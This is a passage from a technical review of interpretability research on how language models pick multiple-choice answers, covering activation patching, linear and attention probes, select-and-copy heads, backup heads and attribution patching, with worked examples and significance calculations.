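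Three of the four content-aligned results fit this well. In the fourth, Llama's −0.281 with swapped texts, the patch moved the logit away from the clean answer. Perhaps the score depends slightly on the option's place in the list, so that a correct second option scores higher than a correct third one. The patch would then raise the score of "green" in third place and lower the logit of "B". Comparing $s_{\text{clean}}$ with $s_{\text{corr}}$ at each newline would settle this without patching. If the two are nearly equal under content alignment, we can't learn from the zeros in the table how the model uses the score.

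### The letter at the option boundary

Patching the whole activation does provide evidence about symbols. When the researchers swapped the labels and aligned by content, they moved the full state from the newline after "B. green" to the newline after "C. green". The option has the same text and list position and is correct in both prompts, so only the labels differ. The patch still restored all of the logit difference in Llama and 76% of it in Qwen.

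The newline must therefore contain information about the label, and the model must use it. This is close to what Feng and Steinhardt found in Tulu 13B, where states copied from the ends of the options carried their labels. It also complicates the idea that models bind symbols late. Each option's letter seems to be available at its boundary as soon as the model has processed the option, but the winning option's letter reaches the answer position late. The four-way probe can't detect the earlier step, because it tests whether the newlines after the final option identify the *winning* letter, not whether the model stores each option with its own letter.

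It is hard to explain why replacing the whole activation in Llama gives a faithfulness of only 0.178 with swapped texts and symbol alignment, when changing the probe direction alone gives 0.747. Wong and colleagues suggest that the full state of "green" doesn't fit in a place where the surrounding tokens are for "black". But symbol alignment creates the same mismatch when the labels are swapped, and there the faithfulness is 0.937. Qwen shows no such drop. It reaches 0.910 in this same condition, its highest value of any kind, and its next highest is 0.760. The researchers also suggest that the models may store their options differently, but two models are too few to show how.

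### Patching the winner's position

Wong and colleagues then patched the subspace read by the four-way probe. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with four rows. If $P$ is the projection onto the space that these rows span, the patch is

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corr}} + P\,(r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{corr}})$$

This patch replaces up to four dimensions instead of one. It had almost no effect at the newlines after the last option or at "Answer". Faithfulness rose sharply only at the final "(", in places above 1, which means the patched run gave the clean answer a higher logit than the clean run did.

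Half of the result at the newlines follows from the design. If the corrupted prompt differs only in its labels, the winner is in second place in both prompts, so a patch that carries over "second" can't change the answer. If the texts are swapped, the winner moves from second to third place, so the patch could have changed the answer, but it didn't. Only the swapped-text result is evidence that the model doesn't use the position signal at this point.

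Changing the correctness scores of two options at the option boundaries has a large effect, while changing the position of the winner after the last option has almost none. One possible explanation is that heads at the answer position attend back to the individual options, find the one with the highest score and copy its letter. The position signal after the last option would then be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Wong and colleagues instead suggest that the model holds the winner there and converts it into a usable form once it reaches the answer prefix. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the difference between patching one dimension and patching several. A failed patch has other possible causes too, which a later section covers.

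The evidence for a two-stage process is uneven. The models use the correctness scores at the boundaries and the letter at the final bracket, but nothing yet shows that they use the winner's position in between.

### The case against a correct-answer feature

*“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that the mechanism suggested by a correctness score at the end of each option can't be the only way models choose an answer, and probably isn't the main one. In that mechanism, the model marks each option as right or wrong when it reaches the end of it, and a head at the answer position attends to the option marked right and copies its letter.

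Part of the argument needs no experiment. Suppose the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". The mark can't have a correct value at that token, because rock beats scissors but loses to paper, and the second option hasn't appeared yet. If the question were instead which of two animals is heavier, each option could get a score for its weight, and a later head could pick the higher one. No fixed score for "rock" would work this way, because every hand in rock-paper-scissors beats one hand and loses to another.

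In the other case, the prompt puts a decisive detail, or the whole question, after the options, so no mark on the options can reflect it.

Both examples are valid, but they rule out less than they may seem to. The rock-paper-scissors example rules out a mark on the first option's own tokens, but the model could still choose before the answer position. After the second hand, it has everything it needs and could record at that point that the first option wins. Wong and colleagues saw a similar record at the symbols, where a trace of a correct *previous* option was clearest in the middle layers.

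### The options-first test

The post's experiments compare the attention heads that models use when the question comes first with those they use when the options come first. The post tested Llama 3 models on four tasks: ARC-Easy, sums of two single-digit numbers, matching a word to its definition, and finding a given word among the options. It then selected three model-task pairs with at least 90% accuracy in both orders.

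| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | ARC-Easy |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Definitions |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Finding a given word |

For each pair, the post listed the heads that together made up 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, with the same heads at the top, ranked the same way. The post infers that, in both orders, these heads rely mainly on something other than marks.

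The overlap is real, but it doesn't establish that the model finds the answer the same way in both orders. A list based on direct effects can easily leave out a component like Chinchilla's L24 H18, which works mainly through later heads. The same final heads could copy the letter in both orders while different earlier components determine where they attend. Those earlier components could read a mark on the option when the question comes first, and compare the options with the question when the options come first. The post acknowledges this possibility.

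Selecting pairs with high accuracy in both orders also favours the post's conclusion. If a model relies on marks, it should do worse when the options come first, because that order makes marks impossible, and the selection removes those cases. Among the discarded pairs, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one task when the options came first, and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on a task other than ARC-Easy. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 41.8% to 74.8% on one task. Even the selected 70B model made almost six times as many errors on ARC-Easy with the options first.

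We also don't know whether the overlap holds outside the Llama 3 family. One of the three pairs is a poor test of how models answer real questions, because finding a given word among the options only requires matching a token.

### Matching the question to an option

If there are no marks, the model needs another way to find the right option. *Listening to the Wise Few* describes *select-and-copy heads*, which offer one. The query at the end of the prompt represents what the question asks for, each option's key represents its content, and the head attends to the option whose key best matches the query. In the cup question, a query for "green" would match the second option's key, even though nothing there marks the option as correct.

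The study scores each option by the dot product of query and key and takes the highest-scoring option as the answer. Reading the answer this way, instead of from the letter logits, improved results by up to 16% for a LLaMA model, so the query-key match can contain information that is missing from the letter logits. Matching works whether the question or the options come first, which makes it a plausible explanation of what the post's models do when the options come first.

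Matching and marking are hard to distinguish by attention alone, since the head attends to the right option in both cases. With marking, the model compares the question and the option at the option itself, and the head can find the result with a fixed query, whereas with matching the comparison happens at the end of the prompt and the query has to change with the question.

### Evidence for marks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

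In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this distinction in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the residual stream down into *features*, directions that are each active on a recognisable kind of text, and labelled each feature by that kind of text. They then split each attention score into terms that each pair a feature from the query with one from the key. The largest terms suggest why a head attends where it does.

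The researchers used a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. They found a fairly small set of attention heads that carried the information from option B to the answer, and "correct answer" features on that option helped draw the heads' attention to it. Part of this attraction came from the part of the query that is the same for every prompt. The heads therefore seem to have a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

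This is what we would expect a mark to look like. It differs from the result in Chinchilla, where Lieberum and colleagues found that the constant part of the query gave the correct letter heads almost no information about which letter to choose. The two results needn't conflict, because the Chinchilla heads attend to the letters, which the model processes before the option texts, while the heads in Haiku attend to tokens from the option text onwards, where a verdict on the option can already exist.

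Kamath and colleagues also changed the features in the keys that the heads use, suppressing "correct answer" on the tokens of option B and adding it to those of A or C. They report that the experiments confirmed the mechanism. This is essentially the symbol-aligned patch of Wong and colleagues, since both make a wrong option look right. But Kamath and colleagues' experiments cover one prompt, and they could only partly trace where the features came from. They found contributions from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question's mention of the end of the war, but errors in their method prevented them from tracing the rest.

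A second experiment suggests how a model might compute such a verdict. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Changing the inputs to these heads from yellow to red was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour first and then compare, but found no clear evidence of that. If heads like these also operate at the end of an option, the model could judge the option without first working out the answer, although the researchers didn't test this on multiple-choice questions.

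### When the options come before the passage

Reading-comprehension questions allow a broader test because their passage can come before or after the options. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, compared the two orders in 21 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy over four datasets was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. Leaving the passage out gave nearly the same score as putting it last.

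Ok and Lee conclude that causal masking causes the gap by keeping information from the passage out of the options' activations. In BERT and similar models, where every token can attend to every other, the order made almost no difference. Unfamiliarity with the unusual order explains little of the gap, since nine instruction-tuned models had much the same gap as their base versions, and five solved examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could also repeat the options correctly, so the options were still available to them.

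They tested this with three changes to the 21 models:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 69.3% | 42.5% |
| Passage last, with the options' activations patched in from the passage-first prompt | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | 54.5% | 62.8% |

The most useful result here comes from the patch, which closed about 40% of the gap by replacing only the activations at the option tokens, in roughly the second half of the layers. On the middle-school exam questions of RACE, it closed half. The computation at the option tokens therefore affects the answers of many models, not just the two that Wong and colleagues studied.

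Blocking attention from the options to the passage had a larger effect, but one that is harder to interpret. When the passage comes last, the options can't attend to it either, yet the models still got 54.5% right, 12 points more than with the block. So the block must have done some damage beyond keeping the options from attending to the passage.

These results do not show that the activations at the options encode whether each option is correct. A passage can also clarify what an option means, for example by establishing who "he" is, and a model could then match the clearer option to the question at the end of the prompt. Probing the patched activations for a correctness score would help distinguish these explanations.

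### Which claims are compatible

The main claims of the post and of Wong and colleagues can both be true. The post shows that models can often answer without correct marks on the options, and it allows that marks may help when the question comes first. Wong and colleagues used only prompts with the question first, and found that changing a correctness score changes the letter the model chooses. A model could have both mechanisms and pass the result of either to the same late heads.

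The disagreement is about how much the marks matter when they are available. The similar lists of heads suggest that they matter little, while the patching results suggest that they matter a lot, at least in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The patching results are more direct evidence because they come from changing the score itself. But they show that a false mark can mislead a model, not that the model needs a true one, since matching might work just as well without the marks.

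Removing the score would test this. A researcher could keep the question first and set the component along $w$ to its average value at every option boundary, so that all four options look equally correct. If accuracy dropped to about the level seen when the options come first, the marks would account for the difference between the two orders. If accuracy barely changed, the model would have another way to find the answer that works without the marks. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is a natural model to start with, since the post and Wong and colleagues both studied it, though on different questions.

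## When no answer can be read from the activations

Sometimes a linear probe does no better on new questions than always guessing the most common letter. The model may not have the answer yet, or the problem may be the probe, its training labels or the token it reads.

### Four benchmarks, two of them nearly flat

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the correct option in three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B). Two of their four benchmarks, BioMixQA (biomedicine) and SciQ (general science), mainly test factual recall. The other two, LogiQA (logic questions from civil service exams) and MathQA (mathematical word problems), mainly test reasoning.

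The researchers ran each question through the model once and saved the activation after every layer at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the letter of the correct option. They split the questions into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four. The baseline was the accuracy of always choosing the most common correct letter.

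On BioMixQA and SciQ, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models. On LogiQA and MathQA, the baselines were 0.28 and 0.24, and the best layers of Llama and OLMo reached only 0.29 to 0.34. Qwen reached 0.46 on LogiQA and 0.35 on MathQA.

| Benchmark | Main demand | Qwen's best gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Recall | 0.69 |
| BioMixQA | Recall | 0.22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 0.18 |
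| MathQA | Reasoning | 0.11 |

The contrast between recall and reasoning is weaker in Qwen than it first appears. The gain on SciQ is much larger than on the other three datasets, but the gain on LogiQA is almost as large as the gain on BioMixQA.

The prompts also differed. The recall prompts gave the question and options and asked for one letter. The reasoning prompts began with instructions to put the reasoning and the answer between separate tags, and ended with an empty reasoning block and the tag that opens the answer. To test whether this caused the gap, Wang and colleagues ran all four benchmarks with both templates. With either template, the best probes were still more accurate on the recall benchmarks, averaged over the three models. The longer template drew attention to its instructions, but the last token's attention to the question and options hardly changed.

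The template is therefore probably not the main cause. But both templates ask for a letter immediately, and the probe reads the last token in both, so swapping them doesn't rule out several other explanations. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the information is absent.

### Possible causes and how to check them

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't have the answer yet | Measure the model's own accuracy on the same questions when it has to answer immediately |
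| The probe reads the wrong token | Probe other positions, such as the option boundaries |
| The probe has the wrong target | Train it on the model's own choice, or on the option's content or position |
| The answer is there, but not in a linear form | Try a more flexible probe, with a control task |
| There are too few questions | Train on a quarter, a half and all of them, and see whether accuracy is still rising |
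| The training failed | Check that the training loss falls and that the probe can find an artificial signal |

The first check is especially useful at the answer position, because the model picks the letter there with a linear readout. In these three models, the normalisation before the output matrix divides the final vector by a single number and scales each dimension by a fixed weight. The ranking of the letters therefore depends only on a linear function of the vector. This makes the parts of the output matrix for the letters a linear probe, and its accuracy is the model's accuracy under symbol scoring.

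If a model answers 42% of the questions correctly in a single pass, a linear probe with 42% accuracy exists in the last layer, and training that produces a probe with 30% accuracy has failed to find it. If the model itself gets only 30%, the trained probe may already capture everything the model could use for its answer.

Wang and colleagues also report LogiQA scores from an ordinary evaluation, in which Llama got 42%, Qwen 54% and OLMo 40%. Each score is higher than that of the best probe for the same model. But these probably aren't single-pass scores, because the evaluation evidently let Llama write out some of its working. In the same evaluation, Llama got 79% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, without an instruction to reason step by step. When Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, told Llama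 3.1 8B to give only the answer, it got 9%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas's results also show that a probe may stay flat because the model has no answer. In one task, several people swap objects and the model has to identify who ends up with what. With five objects, guessing gives 20%. Llama got 16% when it answered directly and 58% when it reasoned first, while Qwen 2.5 7B got 19% and 84%. But on a logical ordering task with five objects, Llama got 37% and Qwen 54% when answering directly, well above guessing. So we can't assume that a model has no answer in a single pass just because the task requires reasoning.

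A linear probe on the last token works for Qwen on the same LogiQA questions, so neither the token position nor the probe's linear form is a general obstacle. Perhaps Llama and OLMo are less able to solve these questions in one forward pass, though they could also store the answer differently.

A shortage of questions probably isn't the whole explanation. The probes found a signal in BioMixQA, which has only 306 questions, compared with 651 in LogiQA and 2,985 in MathQA. But a weak signal takes more data to learn than a strong one, and this comparison doesn't apply if the probes used the same number of questions from each benchmark.

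### How far above the baseline is far enough?

Suppose a probe gets 0.31 on 500 test questions and the baseline is 0.28. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

The probe scores 1.5 standard errors above the baseline. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, even if the researcher tested only one layer.

Researchers usually test every layer and report the best one, which inflates the result. With 32 independent layers, the best would on average score about 2.1 standard errors above the true accuracy, so if every probe had a true accuracy of 0.28, the best would score about 0.32. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller. To measure it, a researcher can shuffle the correct letters among the questions, retrain the probes for all layers, record the highest accuracy, and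 repeat this a few hundred times. The real peak counts as evidence only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled peaks. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another also avoids the inflation.

The same arithmetic can show that a result called "flat" is above the baseline. If the MathQA probes used all 2,985 questions, the standard error is about 0.008, and even a peak of 0.29 is six standard errors above the baseline. Picking the best of 32 layers can't explain that gap, so the correct letter would be faintly but reliably readable. On LogiQA's 651 questions, a peak of 0.29 wouldn't be evidence of a readable answer, but 0.34 would be more than three standard errors above the baseline.

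It also helps to know how small a signal the test could have found. Even for a single layer, a researcher needs about 1,800 test questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 0.28 to 0.31.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used a probe to look for the position of the eventual answer to MMLU questions in the activations at the end of a prompt that asked the model to reason first. Before looking at the result, they tested the probe's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal for the answer's position to the activations. The probe identified every answer when the signal was at full strength and 88% at a tenth of that strength. On the unaltered activations it identified 26.6%, compared with 25% for guessing and 27.6% for always choosing the most common position.

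Finding the artificial signal but not the answer is a much better null result than low accuracy alone, because it shows that the procedure works. The model could still store the answer in a different form from the artificial signal. In an earlier version of the test, the probe couldn't find the artificial signal either, so the researchers treated that version as uninformative.

Han and colleagues apply the same rule to probes that fail to train. On one of their other tasks, some probes finished training with a higher loss than they started with. Their final losses were about the same as for uniform guessing. They report no accuracy for these probes and don't count the failures as evidence that the information is missing.

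### Trying other tokens and targets

The simplest remedy is to train the same kind of probe at a different token. As the previous section described, probes at the option boundaries can identify the correct option before the model reaches the answer position. In questions without options, the answer can appear even earlier. *MicroLens* (2026) describes asking Gemma 3 4B to name the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. Vocabulary projection at the question mark ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

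If a probe succeeded at another token, that would still support the claim that the model has the answer before it writes anything, but the claim about where the answer is would have to change. Searching more tokens also requires a stricter test. Ten positions and 32 layers make 320 probes, and the best of 320 will look good by chance more often than the best of the 32 at a single position.

A probe can be trained to predict the wrong target even when it is applied at the right token. Wang and colleagues trained their probes to predict the correct option, so a probe that perfectly recovered the model's own choice could be no more accurate than the model. Training would also be harder on questions that the model often gets wrong, because many of the labels would not match the signal in the activations. Using the model's own letter as the label avoids both problems. Success would then show that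 the model has made its choice, which is what a localisation study usually needs to show, rather than that the model knows the correct answer.

A model's activations may also represent the content of its answer before they represent the letter. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses yes/no questions and randomly assigns "yes" and "no" to the labels (A) and (B). Its probe predicts "yes" or "no" rather than the letter, using the difference between the average activations for the two answers just before the model starts to reason. If the activations at this point represent "yes" but not its letter, a probe for the letter will do no better than guessing.

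This kind of target requires answers that recur across questions. Most options in LogiQA and MathQA don't recur, so a probe can't have a fixed output for each. Where this target works, the claim is about the answer's content rather than its letter, and symbol binding is left for a later step.

### More flexible probes and control tasks

An activation can contain the answer in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose the answer is A when two of the activation's dimensions have the same sign and B when their signs differ. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then mean A, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean B. No straight line separates the two pairs, but a small neural network can learn the rule.

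The danger is that a flexible probe may work out the answer itself. If an activation contains only the two numbers in a sum, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to add them, even though the model hasn't. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address the related problem of a probe that learns its labels by heart. They train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, such as a random part of speech for each distinct word. The same word has the same random label in the training and test data, so a probe can do well by memorising words. They define the probe's *selectivity* as

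$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For example, a linear probe that gets 60% on the real task and 30% on the control has a selectivity of 30 points. A neural network that gets 65% and 55% has a selectivity of only 10 points, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that, in predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than neural networks with similar accuracy.

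Selectivity isn't a perfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it got 74% on a control task, although other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper explains that the activations may contain the information the control task requires. For instance, if an activation identifies the word, a probe can easily learn a random label for that word.

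In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two probes on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, as it answered multiple-choice questions. One was a linear probe, which reads the activations one token at a time. The other was an *attention probe*, which takes a learned weighted average of the activations at all tokens so far and then classifies the answer.

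| Probe | Accuracy, averaged over the response |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, one token | 31.9% |
| Attention probe | 88.0% |
| Attention probe trained on random letters | 28.2% |

From the linear probe alone, the answer would have seemed almost unreadable. The attention probe's success shows that the information was there, but not at every token.

The control with random letters is less informative. If each question has its own random letter, no probe can predict the letters of new questions, no matter how much it computes. The low score helps to rule out a leak between the training and test data, but the probe could still be solving the questions itself. For option boundaries, a better control would label each colour word "right" or "wrong" at random and keep that label across questions, as Hewitt and Liang did with words.

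Han and colleagues found better evidence using the same type of attention probe on Qwen3 8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself would have given the correct answer more often.

A larger probe doesn't always help. On a synthetic reasoning task, Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size, up to a neural network with 6.3 million parameters, to read the answer from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. Accuracy on the training questions rose with size from 30% to 96% because the larger probes memorised them, but accuracy on new questions stayed between 16% and 19%, about the level of guessing.

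If a flexible probe succeeds and passes a suitable control, the result still supports the claim that the answer is present in the activations, but not that it is linearly encoded. If the control suggests that the probe computes much of the answer itself, the result supports only the weaker claim that the activations contain what is needed to find the answer.

### Reading the choice from an attention head

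Researchers can also read the choice without training a probe, by using the query-key scores of select-and-copy heads described in the previous section. *Listening to the Wise Few* computes these scores with each option's key taken at the newline after the option, and leaves out the rotation that these models apply to queries and keys to encode the distance between tokens.

The study picked the best head for each benchmark using 5% of the questions and measured its accuracy on the rest, so choosing the best of many heads did not inflate the results. The table gives the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, with no solved examples in the prompt.

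| Benchmark | Model's own letter | Best head |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% |

On HellaSwag, one head in the middle of the network picks the right option far more often than the model outputs that option's letter. Part of this gap comes from the model's trouble with the multiple-choice format, since solved examples and the PriDe correction both narrow it. On MMLU, though, the best head in Llama 3 70B was slightly less accurate than the model itself (74.5% against 75.3%).

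The study also set the outputs of all the select-and-copy heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the model needs these heads, although removing many heads at once may also damage other parts of the computation.

A linear probe can miss the option that such a head selects. In the cup question, the query at the last token may represent "green", which is first in some prompts and fourth in others. Before the head copies its selection to the last token, a probe trained to predict the letter from that token will perform at chance, because "green" appears with every letter equally often. After the copy, a probe there should be able to read the selection.

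If the head scores succeed where a probe failed, that would support the claim that the model can match the question to an option, rather than the claim that the last token holds the answer. The study didn't test this method on LogiQA or MathQA, where the probes of Wang and colleagues found little, so we don't know whether it would find anything there.

### Probing while the model reasons

When a model can't answer in a single pass, a researcher can let it write out its reasoning and probe for the answer along the way. If a probe works halfway through the reasoning, it supports a claim about when the answer forms, rather than the original claim that the answer was already there at the end of the prompt.

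Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes to predict the answer letter that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B would finally choose, given any initial part of the model's reasoning. Both models are much larger than most of those in the previous sections. On MMLU, the probes were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually.

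The researchers also cut the model's reasoning short and made it choose a letter immediately. These forced answers followed a similar pattern, with accuracy high from the start on MMLU and rising gradually on GPQA-Diamond. This is good evidence that the probes' weak early results on GPQA-Diamond reflect the model and not just a failure of the probes.

An answer that is readable early can still change. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 would print, its reasoning first moved towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, the reasoning brought up the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

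Smaller models tend to settle on an answer later. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) similarly finds that on maths and logic tasks the answer becomes readable mostly near the end. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes the change as abrupt. Across three model families, it finds a point, often a single step, after which the probability of the final answer hardly changes.

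A late rise in probe accuracy may only mean that the model is about to write the answer. Han and colleagues tested this on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. In Qwen3.5 4B, a probe for the final answer was 18% accurate sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 39% accurate four tokens before, and 86% accurate one token before. When the model was about to name a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that candidate with 97% accuracy, while another, trained on the same activations, predicted the final answer with only 22% accuracy, close to guessing.

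In Qwen3 8B on MMLU, by contrast, the final answer was easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable even before the reasoning mentioned any letter. The model, task, tokens and probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Anyone who probes for the final answer during reasoning should therefore also train a probe for the next option mentioned and compare the two probes at the same tokens.

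Mehrafarin and Konstas patched activations from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the last token of the prompt that asks for an immediate answer. They then checked whether the model now answered correctly. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% from Qwen 2.5 7B led to a correct answer. For each question, they averaged the activations that worked, subtracted half the average of those that failed, and turned the activation at the prompt's last token to point in the resulting direction. Mean accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen.

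The researchers used the answer key to sort activations from text in which the model had already done some of the work of answering, so the results don't show that the prompt's own activations contained the answer. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was no better than without the intervention. The useful part of each direction was therefore specific to its question, as we'd expect if it added the answer or an intermediate result that was not yet in the activations at the prompt's last token.

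## When the answer can be read but changing it has no effect

Wong and colleagues could read from the newlines after the last option which option the model would choose, but patching the subspace their probe read hardly changed the answer. The model may not use that information. If it does, later components may compensate for the change, other components may carry the same information, the patch may cover too few dimensions, or it may put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. The opposite error also happens when a patch changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

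### Information that the model ignores

The clearest cases come from MLPs. An MLP expands the vector at a position into a longer hidden vector, then multiplies this by its output weights to return to the size of the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden vector has 3,072 dimensions and the output has 768, so changes to the hidden vector within a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. This subspace is the *null space* of the output weights, and the remaining dimensions, which do affect the output, form the *row space*. A probe can read information from the null space even though patching it can't change the answer.

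In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. A direction in the null space of the layer 8 MLP distinguished sentences that name Mary first from those that name John first, but patching along it had no effect on the difference between the two names' logits.

By contrast, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that every later component ignores. Information there can still be a by-product, but only in the sense that the components that read it don't affect the answers under study. This is harder to show, because a patch can also fail to change the answers for other reasons.

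### Later components that compensate

Some components show *backup behaviour*, meaning they do little on ordinary prompts but become active when a patch disturbs an earlier component. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found that this behaviour can make an important component look unimportant when it is patched. GPT-2 Small, for example, has "backup name mover" heads, which act somewhat like the heads that normally copy the correct name.

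Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "B" relative to "A", and a patch removes this contribution. If a backup head then adds 2.5, the logit difference falls by only 0.5. A researcher can reveal the first head's role by repeating the patch while holding the backup head's output at its original value. The difference then falls by the full 3. Path patching applies the same idea to one connection at a time. Such compensation could explain why some components in Chinchilla had much smaller total effects than direct effects.

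Patching a component while holding later components fixed measures its direct contribution to the answer. This doesn't show that the model depends on the component, since the model may answer just as well without it when later components can adjust.

### Searching for components that patching misses

A thorough search by patching is expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion MLP neuron activations to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a faster method called *attribution patching*, or AtP, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch:

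$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{source}} - n_{\text{base}})^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is a component's activation, $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the output, and the patch is taken from the *source* prompt and applied to the *base* prompt. The gradient comes from the base prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which AtP misses important components. One occurs when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. If the attention on the correct letter is 0.99 and the patch lowers that letter's attention score by 10, the gradient estimate is a fall of about 0.10, but the attention falls by about 0.99, to less than 0.01. This error could matter for multiple-choice questions, where some heads attend sharply to one letter. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention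 weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

The second problem is cancellation. Take the head that adds 3 directly and loses 2.5 through a later layer. If the gradient overestimates the loss as 3, AtP gives the head a score of zero. AtP\* deals with this by *GradDrop*, which repeats the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer:

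$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\right|$$

In a model with 32 layers, blocking the compensating layer gives an estimate of 3, while the other estimates stay at zero. The head's score is 3/31, or about 0.1. This understates the head's effect, but the score is no longer zero, so the head can appear in the ranking.

The researchers tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts included some about names and cities, but no multiple-choice questions. AtP\* found important components with less compute than the alternatives. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

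AtP\* only partly solves the problem of backup behaviour. Kramár and colleagues check its highest-ranked components with ordinary patches, which will again make a head with a good backup appear unimportant. To find compensation, a researcher has to repeat this check with the later layer held fixed.

### Information spread over several components

Suppose two attention heads both carry the choice to the answer position, and either is enough to produce the right letter. Patching only one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the original choice, but patching both changes it. The heads' separate effects therefore add up to zero, however many prompts the researcher uses.

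One solution is the *subsampling* method that Kramár and colleagues describe, which patches random sets of components. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. If each set includes each of two redundant heads with a probability of one half, then half of the sets with the first head also include the second. The first head therefore scores half of the full effect instead of zero. The method assumes that effects roughly add up. This score would be wrong as an estimate of a single patch's effect, but it is useful for finding redundant heads.

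Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, shows how poorly the effects of individual connections can predict their combined effect. On the colour questions, the researchers measured how far circuits of different sizes were from reproducing the behaviour of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where 0 is a perfect match. Random circuits scored 0.73, circuits built from the exact effect of each connection scored 0.36, and the best attribution method scored 0.05. The exact method may have done worse than the best attribution method partly because it runs so slowly that the researchers had to use fewer examples. They also point out that both methods test each connection alone, so neither directly measures how connections work together.

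### Subspaces that are too small

A probe could read something about the answer from one coordinate of a query, even though changing that coordinate isn't enough to select another option. In the earlier invented example of a head that attends to the letters, the query for "second option" was (1, −1, −1) and the query for "third option" was (−1, 1, −1). Patching only the first coordinate of the "third option" query into the "second option" query gives (−1, −1, −1). Its dot products with the four keys are −3, 1, 1 and 1, so the second, third and fourth letters tie. Patching the first two coordinates gives the complete query for the third option.

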